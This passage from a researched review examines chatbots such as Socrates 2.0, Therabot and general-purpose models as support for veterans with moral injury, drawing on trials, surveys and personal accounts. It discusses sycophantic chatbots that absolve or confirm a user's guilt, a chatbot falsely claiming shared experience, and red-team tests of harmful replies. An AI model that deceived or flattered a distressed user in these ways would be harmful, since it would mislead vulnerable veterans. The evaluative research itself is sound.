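A chaplain can discuss sin, forgiveness and penance as moral questions, not just as symptoms. This matters to veterans who believe that only God can forgive them. *Engaging in moral learning* examines how Dutch veterans experienced one-to-one meetings with military chaplains. *The cost of war*, an editorial on this and related studies, describes chaplains helping veterans explore moral concerns, trust themselves again and recognise the political side of moral injury. With the checkpoint soldier, a chaplain might discuss what both he and the government that sent him there owe the family.

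A new VA pilot, the Mental Health Clinician / Chaplain Collaboration (MC3), will test chaplain-led support without any digital programme. FindATrial's *Mental health clinician and chaplain teamwork for moral injury* describes a plan to enrol up to 20 veterans in Little Rock and Pittsburgh. Chaplains will lead up to 12 sessions on forgiveness and reconnecting with the community, while the veterans continue to see a mental health clinician. The researchers will use interviews at the start and after six months to help refine the programme for a later randomised trial.

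The MC3 pilot mainly tests whether chaplains can deliver the sessions as planned and whether veterans find them acceptable. It has no comparison group, so it can't show that chaplains reduce moral injury or do so better than an app. Veterans qualify if an event they witnessed, committed or failed to prevent bothers them at least moderately, so some may have moral distress rather than moral injury. The pilot excludes anyone receiving or about to start cognitive processing therapy or prolonged exposure, the VA's main PTSD treatments. This will make any improvement easier to interpret, but the pilot won't show how chaplains' work fits with those treatments.

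*Conceptualizing moral health for military moral injury care* sets out the theory behind the moral engagement group, a 12-week programme with a chaplain and a psychotherapist. The programme includes a ceremony in which veterans describe harms and their moral effects to relatives, clinicians and members of the public. Chaplains then lead the audience in a response that acknowledges shared responsibility. For the checkpoint soldier, this would mean acceptance by people who know his face and what he did. It would also be frightening, and he might need months to prepare.

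### Can a chatbot stand in for a peer?

A chatbot can match some of what a good peer offers. Someone can talk to it about their pain at three in the morning, or for four hours, and it won't get tired or cry. Some respondents to a 2023 survey by Bottrell, Fannon and colleagues, in *Social Technology, Mental Health Support and Suicide Prevention*, found this appealing. One wrote that people could express themselves without feeling bad about another person's reaction.

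Of the 296 veterans and serving personnel surveyed, 70% thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot for mental health support. One objected that AI "hasn't been in those situations to offer real advice". The respondents belonged to an advisory panel run by two consulting firms, and only 35% were familiar with chatbots as a source of such support. Opinions may have changed as more people have tried chatbots, but the objection about AI's lack of experience still applies.

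An LLM can describe a checkpoint convincingly because it has learned from the writing of people who stood at one. Passing on their accounts may help a veteran who thinks he is the only one to have had such an experience. But the LLM has no experience of its own to share. If it told him "I've been there too", it would be deceiving him, and the discovery could be especially damaging if his injury began with betrayal. Blake avoids this problem because trainees know he is a simulation.

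Shared experience also makes a peer's encouragement more credible. A veteran who once killed a family by mistake and now coaches his daughter's football team is evidence that ordinary family life is possible afterward. A chatbot can tell a soldier that people recover, but it can't offer its own recovery as evidence.

There is little evidence that peers do better than software at routine coaching, such as explaining a lesson or suggesting the next exercise. Many veterans don't want a peer for this, and in an earlier study cited in the webSTAIR paper, 55% of those offered one declined. None of these studies compared a chatbot with a peer for moral injury, where the reasons for preferring a peer are strongest.

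Peer support also lets people help others. One Togetherall member described supporting others on good days as part of their own recovery. The checkpoint soldier can't bring back the family, but he could sit with a younger veteran who has just admitted to something similar, and that might be part of how he makes amends. He can talk to a chatbot for as long as he likes, but that doesn't give him anyone to help.

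## Studies of AI dialogue about guilt and trauma

In cognitive processing therapy, patients practise Socratic questioning between sessions, usually on worksheets that many never finish. Researchers at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago built an LLM chatbot, Socrates 2.0, to ask the questions instead. It came out of Road Home, Rush's programme for veterans and their families. It is meant to hold a conversation about whether a painful belief is true, which is close to what a veteran with moral injury might want from software. The evidence on it is thin so far. The best-known trial of an LLM therapy chatbot tested a different one, Therabot, and did not cover PTSD.

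### How Socrates 2.0 works

Held (2024), in *A Novel Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Generative AI Tool (Socrates 2.0)*, explains that the tool's first version was a single LLM instructed to conduct a Socratic dialogue. It rambled, forgot its role in long conversations and repeated itself. For example, it could ask for the evidence for and against a belief again after the user had already answered. It also couldn't tell when to stop. According to Rush's *A New Era in Mental Health Care Innovation*, the team had seen psychologists in training get stuck on one question in much the same way. The team gave the chatbot a supervisor because trainees have supervisors to correct them.

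Socrates 2.0 has three parts, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o with different instructions. The user sees only the AI therapist, which introduces itself as an AI and asks the user for a belief they would like to explore or change. A hidden AI supervisor suggests better questions to the therapist during the conversation. A hidden AI rater estimates how strongly the user still holds the belief. If the estimate isn't changing, the therapist tries another kind of question, and if it has fallen far enough, the therapist ends the conversation. The developers had to rewrite the instructions because the three parts began thanking one another for their insights where the user could see it.

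The supervisor in Socrates 2.0 can't block a bad reply, because the user sees the therapist's answer as soon as it is ready. The therapist takes about two seconds to respond and the supervisor nearly eight, so the supervisor's advice can only improve later answers. The team tested more than 500 scenarios meant to provoke harmful replies, including encouragement of self-harm, racist remarks and flirting. Socrates 2.0 gave such replies in fewer than 1% of cases, and the supervisor usually got the conversation back on course within three or four exchanges. These results are reassuring about overtly harmful replies, but the supervisor runs on the same model as the therapist, so it may miss errors that the model doesn't recognise, such as comforting someone too soon.

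The rater poses a problem when the belief behind a person's guilt is true. Held gives the example of a trauma survivor who thinks "If I had dressed differently, I would not have been assaulted." If that belief weakens, the survivor is better off. But if the checkpoint soldier fired in anger and enters the belief "I killed them because I wanted revenge," a falling estimate would mean that the software had weakened a true belief, yet this would count as progress. The tool is meant for "unrealistic or unhelpful" beliefs, and a true belief can be unhelpful. The developers intended patients to use it with a clinician, who could help them choose a suitable belief, but someone using it alone would not have that help.

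### Four weeks with Socrates 2.0

*AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0* (Held, 2025) reports an uncontrolled study of 61 adults who used the chatbot as often as they liked for four weeks. They joined through social media posts or word of mouth, and needed only an interest in online mental health tools, not a diagnosis, a military background or a traumatic experience. About three-quarters had been in therapy at some point. Participants used the chatbot an average of 6.7 times, with about ten exchanges per conversation.

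Participants filled in short symptom questionnaires before and after the four weeks. The PTSD questionnaire was a four-question version of the PCL-5.

| Symptoms (range of scores) | Before | After | Fall | Average standard deviation | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD (0–16) | 5.89 | 4.66 | 1.23 | 4.34 | 0.28 |
| Depression and anxiety (0–12) | 4.02 | 3.13 | 0.89 | 2.98 | 0.30 |
| Social anxiety (3–15) | 8.20 | 7.33 | 0.87 | 3.46 | 0.25 |
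| Obsessive-compulsive (0–16) | 4.28 | 3.07 | 1.21 | 3.65 | 0.33 |
| Mood swings and psychosis (0–25) | 4.30 | 3.74 | 0.56 | 4.75 | 0.12 |

The paper doesn't give a formula for *d*, but dividing each fall by the average of the standard deviations before and after reproduces all five figures. For PTSD, the fall was 1.23 and the standard deviations were 4.27 and 4.41, which average 4.34, so *d* = 1.23 ÷ 4.34 = 0.28. Some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the individual changes instead. For PTSD, that was 3.25, which would give a *d* of 0.38.

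The 0.28 for PTSD with Socrates 2.0 is the whole change in one group of people, so it isn't comparable with the 0.28 for clinician-supported PTSD Coach, which was an advantage over usual care.

Chance probably doesn't explain the fall in PTSD scores, since the 95% confidence interval is about 0.4 to 2.1 points. But some participants would probably have improved anyway, and the study admitted people who were in treatment. The survey-only group in the MOVED trial improved nearly three times as much on PTSD symptoms as this study's participants did. A trial with a comparison group might show that the chatbot helped, made no difference or hindered improvement.

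Held describes the participants' symptoms as generally mild, but their average PTSD score was above the cut-off of 4 that the paper cites for probable PTSD, both before and after the four weeks. Some participants may have had serious trauma symptoms, but four questions without an interview can't establish that.

Most participants liked the chatbot, and 87% said they would use it again. Several felt that it didn't judge them, and some told it things they would have hesitated to tell a therapist. Others used it to rehearse what they would later say to their therapist. One participant had used it so much that they could predict its questions and had started asking themselves the same ones, a skill the worksheets are supposed to teach.

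The main complaint was repetition. One participant wanted straight answers, but "it kept asking me questions on my questions." Others found the replies shallow, including on trauma. Held attributes some of this to the Socratic method, in which the chatbot deliberately withholds advice, and some to the supervisor, which steers the conversation back to the original belief when the user tries to change the subject. Participants also wanted the chatbot to remember earlier conversations. Without that memory, a veteran with moral injury who had finally managed to describe a killing might have to describe it again the next time he logged in.

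### What clinicians thought, and the lack of results from veterans

The team first showed Socrates 2.0 to six clinicians at Rush who knew Socratic dialogue well, and five said they would consider using it with patients. These clinicians were a sympathetic audience because they worked at the hospital that built the tool and were used to trying new methods. In a companion study, according to Held's summary, a wider group of clinicians found the tool generally acceptable and feasible, and thought it could make homework more approachable. Rush adds that some worried about losing their jobs to it, but most came to see it as something like a better worksheet. A few tried out questions on it before asking their own clients. These findings do not show whether patients recover faster when their therapists assign Socrates 2.0 than when they use paper worksheets. Held proposes that comparison for a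 future trial.

The chatbot came from a veterans' programme, but the team doesn't appear to have published results from veterans. Rush mentions further feasibility and safety studies with partner organisations. It is also one of several collaborators in a Stanford University centre that has an $11.5 million federal grant to develop AI tools for PTSD treatment.

### The Therabot trial

Therabot has much stronger evidence, but for other conditions. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. PTSD was not among the conditions. Half the participants got Therabot for eight weeks, with daily prompts to use it for the first four, and half went on a waitlist.

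Users sent an average of 260 messages and spent more than six hours with the chatbot. Their symptoms improved more than those of the waitlist group in all three conditions. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal, reports four-week effect sizes of 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for weight concerns, both large by convention.

Publicity for the Therabot trial made the benefit sound larger than it was. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) led with a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms, but that figure covers only the Therabot users. By the eighth week their depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points, while scores on the waitlist had fallen by 4.2. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, compared the results to those of "gold-standard" cognitive therapy, but the trial couldn't test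 that comparison because no group received therapy from a person. The Mental Elf also points out that participants knew which group they were in and that about a quarter were having other treatment.

The review *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* notes that people in the eating disorder group were at risk but had no established disorder, so the result for that group is evidence about prevention.

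Trained staff also read every reply after Therabot had sent it and contacted the participant if something was wrong. They corrected 13 replies, for example where the chatbot had given medical advice, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. Participants sent roughly 27,000 messages, so staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. That is a low rate if the reviewers shared a clear idea of what made a reply bad. They could easily recognise medical advice, but whether a kind reply about guilt was wrong may depend on facts the user never mentioned.

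Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the Therabot trial, told Valley News (2026) that Therabot is still available only in approved studies and that he couldn't say whether it would ever reach the market. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) describes further trials as finishing or about to start.

### What an LLM does without clinical instructions

A veteran who uses a general-purpose chatbot has neither the Rush supervisor nor the Dartmouth reviewers. *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what might happen, by comparing two versions of GPT-4. One had no instructions for therapy. The other was told to act as a therapist and given examples of useful questions and a technique called the downward arrow, in which the therapist keeps asking what a thought would mean if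 it were true until the patient reaches the underlying belief.

In the first test, both versions of GPT-4 responded to patients' remarks from 366 real counselling conversations, and the researchers compared the replies with what the human therapists had said. About half of the therapists' 7,669 remarks were questions, and only 10% offered a plan or a solution. The version with instructions also asked questions more than half the time. The version without instructions rarely asked questions, and its most common response was normalising, or telling people that their reactions are understandable. The version with instructions made the same kind of remark as the therapist 43% of the time, compared with 16% for the version without them.

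These percentages warrant some caution because another LLM did the sorting, and a reply can differ from the therapist's and still be good. To save money, the researchers showed each version only the patient's latest remark. Without the rest of the conversation, a model may well ask fewer sensible questions.

In the second test, an LLM played patients with PTSD and other disorders for four rounds of conversation. In every reply to the PTSD patient, the unadapted version recommended treatments, including eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), a trauma therapy. The information was reasonable and might be welcome to someone who had never heard of these treatments, but the patient had barely begun to describe what was wrong. The version with instructions asked what had gone through the patient's mind when something brought the memory back.

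The researchers also simulated a PTSD patient who didn't want to talk. The version with instructions replied "Whenever you are ready" and waited. The unadapted version remarked that it was an AI and asked another question. These few example conversations with a simulated patient show that the failure can happen, but they don't measure how often. They also show that a page of instructions can change an LLM's manner a great deal without retraining.

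None of this research was about moral injury, but it is relevant to three mistakes an AI system could make when someone confesses to something: arguing with the guilt, absolving the person too quickly, and agreeing that they deserve to be condemned.

### Arguing with guilt

The bluntest form of this mistake is to tell someone that what happened wasn't their fault. *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability*, a randomised online experiment from October 2026, gives the usual reason to avoid it. People may resist direct correction, whereas questions about evidence and alternative explanations may help them treat the thought as something they can test. One of the experiment's feedback styles was based on this reasoning, but the experiment used scenarios rather than conversations with patients.

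Repeated questions can also become an argument, which is why the complaints about Socrates 2.0 matter. A veteran might accept that he did wrong and want to talk about what he owes the family. If the AI supervisor treats this as straying from the topic, the AI therapist will bring him back to whether the belief is true. Gray and colleagues made a similar objection to human therapists. The study of 61 users didn't report which beliefs people brought, so it can't show whether this happens.

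*The Art of Socratic Inquiry* (2026) describes an add-on for LLMs that is meant to improve their questioning. Before the model writes anything, the add-on selects a goal for the next question and then a suitable pattern for it. Developers could in principle add other goals, such as acceptance or making amends, and have the add-on switch to them when the user has clearly taken responsibility. The published version is designed for questions in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy, so it would probably be better at continuing this line of questioning than at ending it.

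### Absolving too quickly

The unadapted GPT-4's tendency to normalise is the most relevant evidence on this mistake. Telling a frightened person that fear is understandable is usually kind and true, but telling someone who shot a family in anger that his reaction was understandable is what Gray and colleagues called moral reassurance. Clinical instructions may not prevent it. Kim and colleagues told their improved version to "normalize his situation rather than providing a solution", which is sensible for a patient with panic attacks, and they weren't writing for people who had done serious harm. A developer who reused the instructions in an app for veterans would build in a tendency to excuse such harm.

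A chatbot's warmth may also make the problem harder for evaluators to notice. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes research that scored a chatbot on a scale designed for human therapists. The chatbot did remarkably well on empathy but struggled to adapt its techniques to the individual user. This combination is a problem for moral injury because a chatbot could sound caring while giving the same gentle answer to a soldier who had no time to think and to one who took revenge.

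User ratings are unlikely to reveal this. In the Socrates 2.0 study, 85% of participants were satisfied, and Therabot's users reported a bond with it similar to the bond patients report with human therapists. Someone who has just heard that he did nothing wrong may be very satisfied at first. The harm would appear later, if the comfort didn't last or if he gave up on making amends because he no longer saw the need.

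Dominic Candido, a psychologist not involved in Therabot, told Valley News that a good therapist works out who the patient is before deciding what to do, partly from behaviour a text chatbot can't see. This matters especially for absolution, because a chatbot may have no sign that the user left something out.

### Agreeing with self-condemnation

A sycophantic chatbot could absolve or condemn a user, depending on what the user seems to believe. Agreement is most dangerous if a veteran types that he is a murderer and that his children would be better off without him. The chatbot could also confirm mistaken guilt without explicitly agreeing, for example by moving straight to a letter of apology.

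Heinz acknowledged to Valley News that the underlying models "can be sycophantic, they can be overly agreeable". SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) reports on a review in *npj Digital Medicine* that examined 119 papers about mental health harms from LLM chatbots and listed 22 types of harm. The reviewers concluded that it remains unclear how often chatbots are sycophantic and how this affects users. This uncertainty applies to confessions of killing as well as to ordinary personal advice.

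The downward arrow carries a related risk. It is designed to uncover beliefs such as "I am evil", and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it can expose patients to these beliefs before they are ready. Their chatbot's task ended when it found the belief, whereas a therapist would then start working on it with the patient. A program that stopped there could lead a veteran to state his worst opinion of himself and then give him no help with it, even if it never endorsed that opinion.

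Existing safety tests don't establish whether chatbots respond safely to guilt. The scenarios described for Socrates 2.0 covered obvious misbehaviour, and the corrections to Therabot came from patients with depression, anxiety or concerns about eating. A reply such as "It makes sense that you can't forgive yourself" contains no slurs, medical advice or encouragement of self-harm. Reviewers could pass it as empathetic, which it would be for some patients.

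### Testing replies to guilt

A useful test would give a chatbot pairs of confessions that differ in a single fact. Clinicians could write two messages ending "It was my fault," one in which the soldier had three seconds to decide and one in which he wanted revenge. If the chatbot replied to both in much the same way, at least one reply would probably be wrong. A third message could leave out the deciding fact, to see whether the chatbot asked about it before offering comfort or suggesting amends. None of the studies described here did this, and none chose participants or simulated patients for having harmed anyone.

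Trials are still needed to test whether good replies reduce distress and improve lives. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone, and measured depression, anxiety and well-being. The same design would suit veterans with moral injury because many can already use a general-purpose chatbot, and a specialised tool that beats a waitlist might still be no better than that.

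Newer models have replaced all those used in these studies, and they may be better at following clinical instructions. Socrates 2.0 ran on GPT-4o, and Kim and colleagues used a preview version of GPT-4 from January 2024. Therabot's developers fine-tuned an existing LLM on dialogues that experts had written or selected, apparently starting from Falcon and LLaMA-2, two open models from 2023. However, Heinz has since described the model as trained from scratch. Kim and colleagues found that their instructions had a similar effect on a small Llama 3 model, but they tested this with only one simulated patient, who had anxiety.

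Better general ability doesn't guarantee better judgement about guilt, so each new model would need its own test. Clinical studies are too slow for that. The Socrates 2.0 study, for example, was due to start recruiting in February 2024 and appeared in December 2025. Researchers could instead rerun a set of paired confessions each time a developer changed the model, and have clinicians read the replies before any veteran used the new version.

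## Surveys, interviews and veterans' own accounts

Some veterans already talk to general-purpose chatbots about the war, regardless of whether anyone has tested the replies. Two have described this at length, and both think it helped. Most veterans say in polls that they don't want this kind of support, but none of the surveys below asked a representative sample of veterans whether they had ever confided in a chatbot.

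### What veterans say they would use

The best figures come from Ipsos' *Veterans' Opinions on Mental Health Care*, a poll of 525 American veterans in August 2025. Ipsos recruits its panel from randomly chosen home addresses and gives a tablet and internet connection to anyone without them, so the sample should include veterans who are rarely online. Ipsos asked the veterans how likely they were to use each of seven "new forms of mental health care".

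| Form of care | Somewhat or very likely, or already using | Not at all likely |
|---|---|---|
| Wearable devices that track sleep, stress or mood | 41% | 38% |
| Online peer-support groups with other veterans | 29% | 45% |
| Apps that teach about mental health tools | 26% | 45% |
| Psychedelic-assisted therapy | 21% | 60% |
| Virtual reality | 20% | 58% |
| AI diagnostic or screening tools | 19% | 60% |
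| AI chatbots | 10% | 74% |

Fewer than one veteran in 200 already used a chatbot, and chatbots ranked last. Given the sample size, the true figure for chatbots in that ranking probably lies between 7% and 13%. The question's wording may have lowered the survey's figure, since veterans who talk to a chatbot about Iraq may not think of that as mental health care. The question also went to everyone, including veterans who need no care. The ranking is therefore more informative than the percentages.

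Ipsos also asked veterans whether they had ever had concerns about getting care. Twenty per cent had worried about being judged or harming their careers, and 17% had wanted to handle things alone. Only 5% had found that providers were too far away, and 5% had found that none had appointments. Few veterans want a private chatbot, although one might ease the two most common concerns.

Respondents to the 2023 survey by Bottrell and colleagues gave some reasons. They preferred telehealth, meaning remote appointments with a human clinician, and 72% said they were likely to use it, although most were under 45 and three-quarters had degrees, which might suggest they would be keen on newer technology. For suicide prevention, 90% found telehealth acceptable and 86% found hotlines acceptable. Peer forums and apps drew moderate interest. Privacy was one of the main objections to chatbots. While 76%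 thought telehealth could keep information safe, 65% disagreed that chatbots would. One respondent called offering a chatbot to veterans "a slap in the face". Others would use one to find a hotline or a nearby hospital but not to discuss their feelings.

These attitudes may have little to do with military service. *Who Wants to Have an AI Therapist?* surveyed 658 clinicians, 451 patients and 520 members of the American public. On average, respondents were neutral to slightly negative about AI treatment and more positive about video therapy. Their general attitude to AI predicted their answers better than whether they were clinicians or patients.

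### Why surveys of the public disagree

Estimates of how many people use AI for mental health support range from 10% to almost 50% across studies of different groups. The lowest is in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). A companion chart, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), breaks the same survey down by age. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) covers a younger group. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of members of a commercial online panel. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study of people who already use generative AI. The highest figure comes from a study of people with psychological conditions, cited in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*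 (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026).

| Source | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Ever, for emotional support | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults under 30 | Ever, for emotional support | 20% |
| RAND | Americans aged 12 to 21 | For advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
| Gawel | Adults who use generative AI | Emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help | Nearly a third |
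| Ueda and colleagues | US adults aged 18 to 49 on an online panel | At least one day in a typical week, for mental health concerns | 35% |
| Study cited by Bernaerts and colleagues | People with an ongoing psychological condition | Psychological support | 49% |

Some of the gap arises because one percentage is a share of AI users and the other is a share of all adults. If half of all adults used generative AI, a third of those users would be only about 17% of adults. Need also matters. In the study Gawel describes, almost half of the AI users in severe distress had turned to it for help.

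Age alone does not explain the difference. Ueda and colleagues' figure for weekly use is well above Pew's figure for adults under 30 who have ever used a chatbot, though weekly use should be rarer. Recruitment probably accounts for much of the difference. Ueda and colleagues' participants take online surveys for payment, and the invitation described a survey about seeking help for mental health. Seventy per cent had seen a mental health professional, and a third had moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety. The researchers warn against treating the sample as nationally representative.

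RAND's figure rose by almost half in a year, from 13.1%, so the veterans' surveys of 2023 and 2025 may already understate current use. The match between the Ipsos and Pew figures, both 10%, means little because Ipsos mostly measured what veterans expected to do, while Pew measured what adults had done.

People may also use a tool they disapprove of. In Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (June 2026), 41% of adults under 30 thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people with depression, while 23% thought they did more to help. Yet this age group is the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support. Among adults 65 and over, 46% were unsure.

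Some veterans may start using a chatbot for something other than mental health support. Graham (2026), in *OpenAI seeks to grow ChatGPT use among veterans*, describes OpenAI promoting ChatGPT for help with benefits, careers and the move to civilian life. More than 20,000 veterans and people leaving the forces have claimed a free year of ChatGPT Plus, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Plus for veterans and servicemembers* (2026), but nobody knows how many of them discuss their mental health with it. Neither of the two veterans whose accounts follow was looking for therapy when he first opened a chatbot.

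### Casey Elliott and Grok

Elliott hunted for roadside bombs in Iraq in 2004. He started using Grok, xAI's chatbot, because he was bored and wanted to see if he could insult it. When that failed, he typed out some of the most horrible things he had witnessed, hoping it would stop responding. Grok kept answering, and he found it hard to stop the conversation.

Grok described moral injury as happening when someone acts against their core values or orders others to, with guilt building as the mind replays "what ifs". This description omits betrayal and failing to prevent a wrong, but Elliott recognised himself in it. When he asked why he had felt guilty nearly every day for 22 years, Grok replied that this didn't mean he was failing, and that addressing moral injury could take time and several approaches. The lines he quotes don't dispute his guilt or absolve him of it.

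Elliott had been seeing a human therapist through the VA since 2016. During one session he realised he had made the therapist cry, and he learned to leave out the ambushes and explosions. He also feared that saying the wrong thing would cause him problems. After the conversations with Grok, he went to therapy and for the first time didn't spend half the session deciding what to hold back. He talked about something shameful he had done one night in July 2004, which he had never been able to discuss with anyone who wasn't there. The memories he described felt less like an open wound.

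Elliott doesn't say what he did that night. He writes that Grok helped him find reasons to stop judging himself. This could mean that he came to accept what he had done, or that he got the kind of comfort Gray and colleagues called moral reassurance. His essay doesn't include enough of the conversation to tell which.

### Richard Gilbert and ChatGPT

The Special Operations Association of America's *AI Helps U.S. Marine Corps Veteran Face Iraq* describes the experience of Richard Gilbert, who fought in Fallujah in 2004 and was a scout sniper in Haditha in 2005. In Haditha, he watched a teenage boy carry a package to a spot where Gilbert expected someone to plant a bomb. The rules of engagement allowed him to shoot, but he waited and gave the boy several chances to turn back. When the boy began setting up the bomb, Gilbert killed him. He later wondered whether he was "a terrible person".

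Other people's reactions hadn't helped. When Gilbert told his church group about the killing, one member suggested that giving the boy so many chances was a sign of love, but Gilbert's negative thoughts continued. At the YMCA where he worked, a customer overheard him talking about Iraq and asked how he could murder women and children. Gilbert threatened the customer, and his manager sent him home.

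An MBA classmate recommended ChatGPT to Gilbert, who used it to soften his emails and, because a brain injury had damaged his memory, to keep track of facts. Later he began talking to it about Iraq. In December 2024 he went back to see his old base, and he valued having "therapy in my hand" wherever he was. He says using ChatGPT taught him to raise difficult subjects with his family.

Gilbert's story is weaker evidence than Elliott's essay, which the military news site The War Horse fact-checked. An advocacy group wrote the story, and Gilbert promotes ChatGPT, jokingly calling himself a "ChatGPT drug dealer". The story quotes none of ChatGPT's replies about the killing, so readers can't judge whether they were wiser than the remark at church.

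### What the two accounts can show

Both accounts suggest that putting a story into words with a chatbot could make it easier to talk to people. Each man had good reason to keep quiet around others, because Elliott had seen his memories hurt a listener and Gilbert had met with open hostility. Both found it easier to talk to people after using a chatbot. Some users of Socrates 2.0 likewise rehearsed what they would tell their therapists. Reluctance to talk is also fairly common outside the military. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 18% of adults said they use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about.

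The accounts can't establish that the chatbot caused the change. Elliott had already had about ten years of therapy. He also went over his worst memories repeatedly, much as patients do in prolonged exposure therapy, and writing in a notebook might have helped as much. For Gilbert, seeing Iraq at peace in person, or getting older, could have mattered more than anything ChatGPT wrote.

Veterans' own accounts also don't show how often these conversations go well. People whose conversations went badly are less likely to write an essay about it, and some may not be alive to do so. Elliott mentions hearing of cases where talking to AI did harm. Gilbert estimates that he has persuaded 50 or 60 other veterans to use ChatGPT. A researcher who interviewed all of them would learn much more than from his story alone.

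Surveys suggest that many people who use AI for mental health support don't confide in a professional. Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed 73 Belgian psychology students who used chatbots for this purpose. Of the 42 who had ever been in therapy, 35 had not told their therapist about the chatbot, although half of the 42 were no longer in treatment and may have had no occasion to. Ueda and colleagues surveyed 511 people who had used both AI and a professional, and 28% reported seeing the professional less often since they started using AI. Some of them may have finished treatment or run out of money, so the figure doesn't show that AI replaced professional care.

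Elliott had a therapist to go back to, and many veterans don't. In *John Oliver Raises Alarm on AI Chatbots as Experts Warn of Risks* (2026), an article on Military.com, the psychiatrist Harold Kudler says the anonymity that helps a veteran open up can also mean that nobody knows he is struggling. Keita Franklin, a former VA adviser on suicide prevention, says a chatbot may be the first place some veterans ever talk about their mental health. About 60% of veterans who died by suicide had had no contact with VA health care in the previous year. If the checkpoint soldier confessed to a chatbot and then told nobody else, he would not have gone on to talk to a therapist as Elliott did.

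### Earlier research on virtual interviewers

The idea that people speak more openly to a machine than to a person is much older than LLMs. In a 1973 study, patients gave more honest answers about suicidal thoughts to a computer than in a traditional assessment. Later work at the University of Southern California used SimSensei, a system whose on-screen interviewer, Ellie, asked set questions aloud, nodded, and made sympathetic remarks such as "I'm sorry to hear that".

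In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested whether people respond differently when they believe a computer, rather than a person, is interviewing them. They recruited 239 civilians through Craigslist and told some that the virtual interviewer Ellie was automated and others that a person in another room was controlling her. They independently varied whether a person was actually controlling her. Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing things and less effort to make a good impression. Who was actually in control made no difference to either measure. The researchers excluded 85 people from the analysis, including those who didn't believe what they had been told, so the result applies only to people who were convinced.

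In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) studied 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan, and had usable data from 24. Each soldier answered three questions about PTSD symptoms on the official post-deployment form (which goes into their military record), on an anonymous computer form, and in conversation with a virtual interviewer. The soldiers reported more symptoms to the interviewer than on either form. Because the computer form was also anonymous, the researchers attributed the extra disclosure to rapport with the interviewer.

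The difference could have other explanations. The interview always came after the anonymous form, so the soldiers had already had time to think about the questions, and the interviewer worded them slightly differently. In a second study, of serving and former personnel, the difference approached but did not reach statistical significance. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Veterans more open with a virtual human than a survey* reports that this study had 132 participants, but presents its result as simply replicating the first.

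Neither military study included a human interviewer, so they can't show that soldiers tell a machine more than they would tell a therapist. A different study of Ellie did include face-to-face interviews. According to *What Role Can Avatars Play in e-Mental Health Interventions?*, most participants felt comfortable sharing information with Ellie, whether Ellie was automated or controlled by a clinician. This doesn't show that they disclosed more to Ellie than to a human interviewer.

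The researchers also promised the soldiers that nobody outside the team would see the recordings, whereas someone who confesses to a commercial chatbot has to trust the company. The interviewer asked about nightmares and being on guard, which are easier to admit to than killing a family.

### What users mean by "trauma-informed"

*Trauma-informed care* means running a service on the assumption that many of its users have been through trauma, and taking care not to make them feel powerless or unsafe again. The usual American framework has six principles: safety, trust, peer support, collaboration, choice, and attention to culture, history and gender. In *Trauma-informed conversational agents for mental health*, Lu, Guha and colleagues (2026) used an online questionnaire with some open-ended questions to ask 606 people who had used a mental health chatbot how far it met this standard.

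Nearly 93% of respondents considered their chatbot trauma-informed, and 84.5% were satisfied with it. A high rating for trust was the strongest predictor of considering it trauma-informed (odds ratio 3.89), and ratings for empowerment and peer support were weaker predictors. People who used a chatbot mainly for convenience were less likely to consider it trauma-informed.

These estimates rest on a small group, since only about 40 people said no, as calculated from the percentages. The link with trust is also close to circular, because trust is part of what "trauma-informed" means.

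The participants were very different from most veterans with moral injury. Lu and colleagues recruited 488 people through Clickworker, a site where people do small online jobs for money, and only five through a health system's patient portal. Sixty-two per cent were women and none was 65 or over. All had already chosen to use a mental health chatbot, which 74% of the veterans in the Ipsos poll said they were not at all likely to do. The researchers asked about adverse experiences such as abuse, neglect and trouble at home, but didn't report whether anyone had served in the military or been to war.

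## Evidence on re-traumatisation and other harms

The checkpoint soldier may well sleep badly the night after he first describes the shooting in detail. If his nightmares ease within a week or two, they were the brief distress that trauma therapists expect. Re-traumatisation means that symptoms return or worsen after a reminder or a badly handled disclosure. The two can look the same on the first night, so researchers have to follow people for weeks to tell them apart.

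### How often symptoms rise during therapy

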